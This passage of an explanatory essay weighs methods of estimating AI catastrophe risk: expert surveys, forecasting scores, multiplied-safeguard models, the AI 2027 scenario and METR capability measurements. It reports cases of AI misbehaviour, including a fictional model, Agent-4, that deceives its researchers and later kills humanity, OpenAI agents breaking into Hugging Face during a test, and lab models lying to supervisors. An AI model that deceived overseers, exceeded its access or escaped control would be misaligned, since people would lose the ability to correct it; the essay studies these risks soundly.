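Surveys reach far more people than tournaments, but each person spends only a few minutes on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% for most wordings and 10% for one.

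About 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The wording mattered much more when researchers were estimating dates. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, though the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, which may have affected the answers.

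A second change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and the other half gave the chance for a given year. The 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Answers that change this much with the wording can't reflect settled beliefs. The estimates of extinction changed less, but that may partly be because 5% is a convenient answer for people who mean "small but worth mentioning".

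Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey, which about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited did. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that such a bias cannot explain the result. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, the organisers paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5%.

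That comparison is good evidence against the charge that activists dominated the survey. It also suggests that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly thought about the subject. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people more concerned, or because concerned people are more likely to learn about it.

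In April 2026, a *Nature* feature on AI doom warnings cited a finding that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the University College London survey behind that figure. The survey, which let people answer in their own words, asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4%.

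The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) went into separate categories. The three categories total at most 8.4%, so catastrophe would still be the chief worry of only a minority. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers in the summer of 2024, two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

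O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than Grace. They emailed 99,516 researchers and report a rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

### No reference class and no theory

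Narayanan and Kapoor think neither surveys nor forecasting tournaments can produce a useful probability of extinction, because forecasters have nothing reliable to base an estimate on.

When an insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident, the choice of reference class might change the answer by only about 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is relevant to the main unknowns: whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people could control it.

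A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a human civilisation, but scientists can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is a much weaker basis for an estimate, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

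The remaining basis for estimates is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor share Bareis and colleagues' complaint that numbers make guesses seem precise. Tournament participants' written reasons included the possibility that AI would accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and the possibility that it would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone could think of such stories, and that superforecasters have no special knowledge of which is more likely.

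### Two forecasters and a one per cent floor

People often trust a forecaster whose reasoning they can't follow, because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and states it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never states a probability below 1%.

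Suppose an event has a true probability of one in 10,000. Forecaster F gives it 0.01% and forecaster G gives it 1%, a hundredfold exaggeration. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, F scores 0.00000001 and G scores 0.0001, so the exaggeration worsens G's score by about 0.0001. Now suppose that each gives some ordinary event a probability of 70%. They score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. That difference of 0.40, which depends on luck, is 4,000 times the effect of G's exaggeration.

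In the full example, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so F and G differ on only one question in 100. Averaged over all the questions, G's penalty is about 0.0000003 points. Scores on single questions typically vary by about 0.3, a million times as much. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so telling F from G takes about a million squared, or a trillion, questions. The logarithmic score, another common rule, penalizes mistakes about small probabilities more heavily, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would still take about a hundred million questions.

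Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck affects them equally wherever they agree, and the number of questions needed falls to roughly 100,000 with either rule. If every question also concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, the number falls to about a thousand, because events that G puts at 1% would happen only about half as often as G expects. A tournament made up of rare events could therefore reveal a habit of exaggeration, which Narayanan and Kapoor claim nobody could detect. But ordinary tournaments contain far too few such questions, and a forecaster who did well on rare floods and coups would not necessarily do well on superintelligence.

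Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong. But the best strategy is to give the average of the range, as they say in a footnote. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%, which is close to the high end but is the correct probability for a person who is that unsure.

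They also argue that people who think AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that in some circles a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Both are plausible sources of bias, but the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, so bias can also run in the other direction.

### Guesses that nobody states

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. AI Impacts defends its survey by arguing that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it relies on a guess about benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes the guess down. An official who calls a risk "negligible" might mean 1% or one in a million, so nobody can show later that the official was wrong. A stated number can at least be compared with other people's, and others can see whether it changes when new evidence arrives.

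The reply is right about clarity, but clarity doesn't make the numbers accurate, and AI Impacts says its own results are only rough estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can sensibly give probabilities for unique events, and want forecasters to predict more measurable things, such as AI's effects on jobs. They object to governments relying on p(doom), and whether such a number can justify a law is a separate question.

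They make forecasts about the same unknowns themselves. In their essay, they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about what would raise it.

Another reader objected to the question itself because there is no obvious version of the future in which nobody does anything about AI safety. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to stop it, and a government can then decide whether to pay for a defence. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Two people with the same opinion of the technology could therefore give very different figures because one expects governments to intervene and the other doesn't.

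### A die with three unseen faces

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thinks much of the trouble with these estimates comes from answering several questions with one number. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

The player knows that at least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, or about 17%. Lohn calls this *belief*. Only two faces are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, or about 67%. A player who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

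A die roll involves chance, but not knowing what is on the unseen faces is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. When the player has seen every face, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability. Lohn argues that with AI, nearly all the faces are hidden.

He suggests that experts divide 100% into three parts: how far the evidence supports a catastrophe, how far it supports the absence of one, and how much they don't know. Belief is the first part. Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the second. To get back to a single probability, Lohn divides the first part by the sum of the first two. Two experts can then give the same estimate of 25% for entirely different reasons:

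| | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows a great deal | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. The first may have substantial evidence that a catastrophe could happen and three times as much that it won't, while the second has hardly any evidence and can rule out almost nothing. A government might want to prepare for the danger that the first expert describes and fund research into the one that the second describes, but it can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of estimate it has received.

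The missing information also affects the result of combining experts' opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are pure ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined belief in one is 32%. If the remainders mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts mostly agree that there will be none, and the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used. In practice, AI experts read many of the same papers, so treating them as independent counts some of the evidence twice. Lohn describes another method for such cases, which works more like an average.

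Lohn also shows that the worried and sceptical groups in the forecasting study could in principle agree about the evidence for catastrophe. He uses probability estimates of 25% and 0.1% for them, respectively. Both groups could have a belief of 0.05% if the sceptics also had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group had almost none. They would then be disagreeing about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the groups' stated reasons make this unlikely, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

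Lohn's formula gives an absurd result for an expert who assigns 25% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0% to evidence against it and 75% to ignorance: the probability comes out at 100%. The formula therefore works only when people have some evidence on each side. Plausibility is close to 100% for almost anything that nobody understands, so it can't help a government choose between unfamiliar dangers. Experts would still be putting numbers on things they do not know, and they have had more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility. Lohn accepts this last point and says the method is meant mainly to communicate risk better, with more accurate measurement a secondary aim. His two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, would be useful even without the calculations.

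### Multiplying the steps

A person who can't guess the chance of a catastrophe directly can break it into stages, estimate each one and multiply. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this with four ways in which humanity might survive:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
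4. People can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have such a goal.

One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to treat four safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. A disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice, so one working safeguard is enough to prevent it. If the safeguards fail independently and each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, that probability rises to about 66%.

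The philosophers try out several characters with different opinions:

| Chance that the safeguard works if those before it have failed | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| A ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Safe goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Detection and disabling | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
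| **Chance that humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on how likely each safeguard is to fail. Multiplied over four safeguards, this becomes a factor of 6,561. Large gaps between people's p(doom) figures can therefore come from much smaller disagreements about each safeguard, and a table like this shows where those disagreements are.

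Cappelen and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that if the first two safeguards together have an 80% chance of working, a person must be at least 75% confident that one of the last two will work to keep the total risk below 5%. They think the difficulties they describe make such confidence hard to justify. But these inputs are judgements too. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to p(doom), that it has no reference class or tested theory behind it, could also apply to each row in the table.

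Cappelen and colleagues' estimate of 6.25% can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100, because it covers the next few thousand years and their definition of destruction includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

### When the safeguards fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of four safeguards gives the chance that all four fail only if the safeguards are independent, and they probably aren't. A world in which companies race carelessly might be bad at agreeing on a ban, at giving AI safe goals and at monitoring it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careful, and each safeguard independently fails 10% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is careless, and each independently fails 90% of the time. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying those four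 rates gives about 6%. The actual chance that all four fail is about 33%, the average of 0.01% in the careful world and 65.6% in the careless one.

Cappelen and colleagues avoid this error in principle by asking for the chance that each safeguard works given that the earlier ones have failed. In the imaginary example, someone who has just seen the first safeguard fail should suspect a careless world and raise the second one's chance of failure from 50% to 82%, which makes the arithmetic correct. But it is psychologically difficult to imagine a world in which several safeguards have already failed, so a person filling in the table may instead enter a general impression of each one.

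Dependence can also lower the risk. If a dangerous system caused a serious accident that people survived, governments might agree to a ban they would otherwise have rejected. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preventing small accidents has a hidden drawback, because it removes the occasions for such a ban.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates uses a model of this kind to reach a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and argues that averages are misleading when the uncertainty about individual steps is very wide. Suppose that the true risk is equally likely to be 0.3%, 3% or 30%. The average is 11%, although two of the three possibilities are far below it. Someone who wants to know what the world is probably like may prefer the middle value of 3%, but the average is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the 30% possibility accounts for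 most of the expected harm.

### Paths that nobody listed

A multiplied total also depends on the list of survival paths being complete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that Cappelen and colleagues neglect a way humanity might survive. Many superhuman AI systems might exist, most with goals that conflict with human ones, and they might keep one another from taking over without humans having aligned or disabled them. Omitting any survival path makes the estimate too high, so Dung regards the method as giving an upper limit.

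The more traditional method takes one way AI might destroy humanity and multiplies the probabilities of the steps it requires. It leaves out every other route to disaster, so it gives a lower limit. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower limit came out above the upper limit, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that it makes much difference. They say that someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will seldom be surprised by a reason not on the list. But people know from long experience why guests miss parties. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so there is less reason to expect the list in that case to be nearly complete.

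Dung's limits, such as the strong optimist's "upper limit" of 0.01%, are also less firm than they sound, because each depends on the guesses that went into it. The survival method can also leave out disasters. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI before anyone had built a very powerful system, but in their table that future would count as one in which humanity survived AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the chance that disasters without any loss of control end in an existential catastrophe, and finds it comparable to the chance when control is lost.

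## Scenarios and extrapolated trends

A scenario follows one path into the future and describes it as though it had already happened. Armies and companies use scenarios to rehearse decisions and find out which of their assumptions matter, and an unlikely scenario can be as useful for this as a likely one. A forecast states how probable something is. Readers easily confuse the two. In April 2025, for example, a newspaper columnist wrote about "a detailed fictional scenario" of superhuman AI under the headline *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025).

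The column was about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, which itself blurs the difference between a scenario and a prediction. It opens with an outright prediction that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, then tells a story in dated episodes. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. His co-authors include the blogger Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record.

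### From coding agents to extinction

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. During 2026 its AI agents take over much of the company's coding, and China merges its leading AI projects into a national effort. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By March OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which also does better research than any human.

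In the scenario AI 2027, an AI system called Agent-4 is misaligned. Researchers find signs that it has deceived them, someone leaks their memo to the press, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China, and by 2030 AI controls a large robot economy and kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

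Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their scenario is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. Up to then, they mostly extend measured trends in computing power, test scores and revenue. They invented the theft, the deception, the committee's vote and the killing, though they give reasons for each.

### Why 2027?

AI 2027's authors never all thought that superhuman AI would probably arrive by 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still the single most likely year. Alexander subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

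When a forecast has a long tail, the most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%, and there is a 75% chance that superhuman AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

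One method of estimating the dates was to extrapolate a measurement by METR, the nonprofit that later examined Anthropic. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon, *h*, is the number of hours a person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the model's chance of success is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025 the best models' horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

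The timing model behind the scenario gave a lot of weight to a curve that rises faster than this, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the physicist and blogger titotal published a critique of that assumption. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take another 45, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This happens whether the horizon starts at one minute or one week, so today's measured ability hardly affects the date. Titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their own model.

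Lifland replied in detail, accepted several of the points and revised the model. He and his co-authors still defend this general kind of curve, arguing that going from two-year tasks to four-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledged the faulty graph. By August 2026 the group was describing "huge weaknesses" in the whole method, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Titotal was therefore largely right about the model, but could not show that the date was wrong.

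### What METR measured in 2026

The trend has held up better than the model built on it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from March 2025, as in the old trend, the figure would have been about six hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but predictions that the trend would flatten were wrong.

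The projected date depends heavily on the doubling time. A horizon of 27 hours grows to a working year of 2,000 hours by about September 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, but not until mid-2030 if it doubles every seven.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's guide to the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the human times are those of people new to the project, such as freelancers, and that most of the tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. The model's 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

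Measurements for the longest tasks have also been uncertain. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the others (METR 2026). In the spring, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR put one Claude model at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of five to 66 hours. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial, and the human testers so few and unrepresentative, that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. That goes too far, since a steep rise on a fixed set of tasks is evidence of greater ability at something. But Witkin is right that separate evidence is needed to show that the gains carry over to ordinary work.

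For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff found useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

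Those numbers imply a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that the famous graphs badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support the first claim better than the second. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. But at the stricter standard of 80% success, Naam finds much slower growth since June, and that kind of reliability matters most to anyone who wants to remove people from the work.

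### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic examines how fast the company's models are improving, and why. Its main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that the company did not achieve this by adding computing power faster. Staff with access to the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated, but if they were right, something other than staff time, such as computing power for experiments, must limit progress, because its pace only about doubled.

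METR says its estimate might be too high because the index is skewed towards tasks with checkable answers, causes other than AI may have contributed, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. It also gives reasons why the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

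Outsiders cannot check much of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a road map. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important numbers in the debate.

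### Ahead of schedule or behind it?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have graded their own scenario twice. They judged that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted in 2025, and 70% to 90% as fast by August 2026. Because nearly half of the 2025 predictions concerned computing power, they averaged the results by category, which gave a figure lower than the 75% a simple average would have given.

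| Prediction in *AI 2027* or its timing model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that in October |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
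| The best Chinese models are six months behind | About seven months in August |
| OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet do so in August |
| Models have an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours in November |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | METR found overall progress at Anthropic about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI |

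The last two rows point in opposite directions. Three working weeks is 120 hours, and even at METR's current rate, public models would need nearly eight months to reach that mark at the easier 50% standard. Companies' internal models are probably closer. The authors calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario on research speed. They credit AI with 80% of a doubling, or about 1.7 times the normal speed (2 to the power of 0.8). That exceeds what the scenario implied, because the scenario's 1.9 applied only to software research, not to all sources of progress.

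A few months earlier, the same measure had looked like one of the scenario's worst failures. According to an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the score was low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, not because the measure had risen slowly since then. Nobody observes this quantity directly, so revising the estimated starting point can turn a correct forecast into an incorrect one.

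The forecasters say their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong poll to measure it. They may be right, but a forecaster who can change the measure afterwards can make most predictions look right. Grading by speed has a less obvious problem. Saying that the world is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace assumes that it is following the scenario's course. A world in which AI automates coding and then causes no catastrophe would have received the same score so far.

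### The timelines of November 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In early 2026 his median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028.

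These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. If companies do, and 2027 passes quietly, the forecasters will not have been wrong.

In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that a speed-up as large as the one METR later reported would occur by November. This suggests that the model was faulty, and they say they could not establish where. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations mostly ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, including surveys of its staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

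Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a superhuman researcher in 2027 less likely than not. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about the date, the second half of *AI 2027* does not follow. In its two studies, METR measured how long a task models can complete and how quickly they are improving, but not whether a superhuman AI researcher would be misaligned, whether its makers would notice, whether they would stop, or whether it could defeat everyone who resisted it. Each of those steps needs separate evidence, and because the scenario requires all of them, each uncertain step makes it less probable.

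The measurements support the case for catastrophe in one way, by weakening the belief that very capable AI is decades away. If it arrives sooner, there will be less time to find out whether methods of control will work on it.

### Ten per cent unemployment

A very useful AI could cause economic collapse without being misaligned. In February 2026 the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI agents, the workers have cut their spending, and companies with shrinking sales have bought more AI to save money. Losses spread to lenders who had financed software companies, and then to the mortgages of people who used to earn high salaries. Citrini stated that the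 scenario was not a prediction.

The financial press reported that investors reacted anyway. On the first trading day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, and shares in companies that the memo had described as vulnerable, such as American Express and DoorDash, fell more sharply. But President Trump had just announced higher tariffs, and the 13% drop in IBM's shares followed an Anthropic announcement about modernising old computer code. It is impossible to separate these causes using one day's prices. Even if the memo had caused the entire fall, that would show only that traders had read it and feared that other traders believed it, not that what it described was likely.

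The spiral would continue to the end only if all responses to it were too small or too late. Central banks could cut interest rates, and governments could send money to the unemployed. Customers who pay less for services that AI has made cheaper would have more to spend on other things. These responses could all fall short, but no trend can be extrapolated to show that they will.

Dario Amodei's warning of May 2025 was a forecast, though a hedged one. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest.

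American unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei spoke and 4.3% eight months later, in January 2026, the last figure before Citrini published. Citrini's scenario required the rate to more than double in under two and a half years. The trading firm Citadel Securities responded to Citrini within days, pointing out that job postings for software engineers, who should have been among the first to suffer, were up 11% on the year. These figures don't refute either account, because both place the damage later.

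National unemployment is also a poor test of the claim about entry-level jobs, since new graduates are a small part of the workforce. In August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using payroll records from the firm ADP, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. This pattern fits Amodei's warning, though the drop is much smaller than half. But technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 would also have hurt young programmers. A study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution two months later found that the overall mix of occupations was changing little faster than it had during earlier waves of technology.

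There is some direct evidence of job losses among entry-level workers, but in early 2026 there was almost none for an economic collapse. A further drop in entry-level hiring would strengthen Amodei's claim about office jobs. It would not be enough to support Citrini's memo, which predicts that lost wages will reduce total spending faster than new uses for the money can replace it.

### Why detail persuades

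The memo and *AI 2027* are both very detailed, down to monthly dates and decimal points. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that added detail can make a claim seem more probable. They described a woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken, very bright and concerned about discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85% of a group of students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

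Some critics thought the students had merely misread the question, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Another experiment is harder to explain away. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in the following year. Half were asked about the United States and the Soviet Union breaking off diplomatic relations. The others were asked about the Soviet Union invading Poland *and* the two powers breaking off relations. Neither group saw the other's question. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the break, more than three times as high.

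People who found it hard to imagine why relations would collapse could picture it once the invasion gave them a cause, and they judged the event by how well the story held together. A reader who doubts that AI could kill everyone may likewise find the idea more believable after reading about a stolen model and a frightened committee. Tversky and Kahneman tested single sentences, so the size of the effect in a scenario as long as *AI 2027* is unknown.

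A broad claim can still be true when a detail of one scenario turns out to be wrong. China's failure to merge its AI projects makes the exact story of *AI 2027* false, but it barely changes the probability that AI will escape human control, which could happen in many other ways. Dismissing the danger because of one wrong detail is therefore a mistake, as is believing in it because a scenario is full of vivid details.

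Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through the details is valuable even when the particular version is unlikely. The record partly supports him. Because the scenario gave specific numbers, titotal could find a flaw in its curve and anyone can see that it was wrong about China, whereas a warning that AI "could" be catastrophic can't be checked in this way.

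A concrete scenario also prompts its opponents to make predictions of their own. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt thought the scenario's authors were "way off" and realised that being right would not count unless he said so in advance. He predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's estimate already casts some doubt on the second prediction, depending on what he meant by "meaningfully".

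## Laboratory tests and real incidents

To learn what AI systems will do with their growing abilities, researchers put models in situations where bad behaviour would help them reach a goal, and record what they do. In July 2026, one such test spread beyond the laboratory when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A model that lies to its supervisor in an experiment is still a long way from a superintelligence that kills everyone. Four further claims have to be true:

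1. The model would also lie without the pressure that the experimenters put on it.
2. It would do so in ordinary use, and not only in tests.
3. More capable models would inherit the tendency, despite engineers' efforts to remove it.
4. Those models could do catastrophic harm before anyone stopped them.

Experimenters who carefully vary the conditions can get good evidence about how a model behaves when it is not under pressure or not being tested. They can learn much less about models that nobody has built, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on theory for their claims about those models.

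### The blackmail experiment

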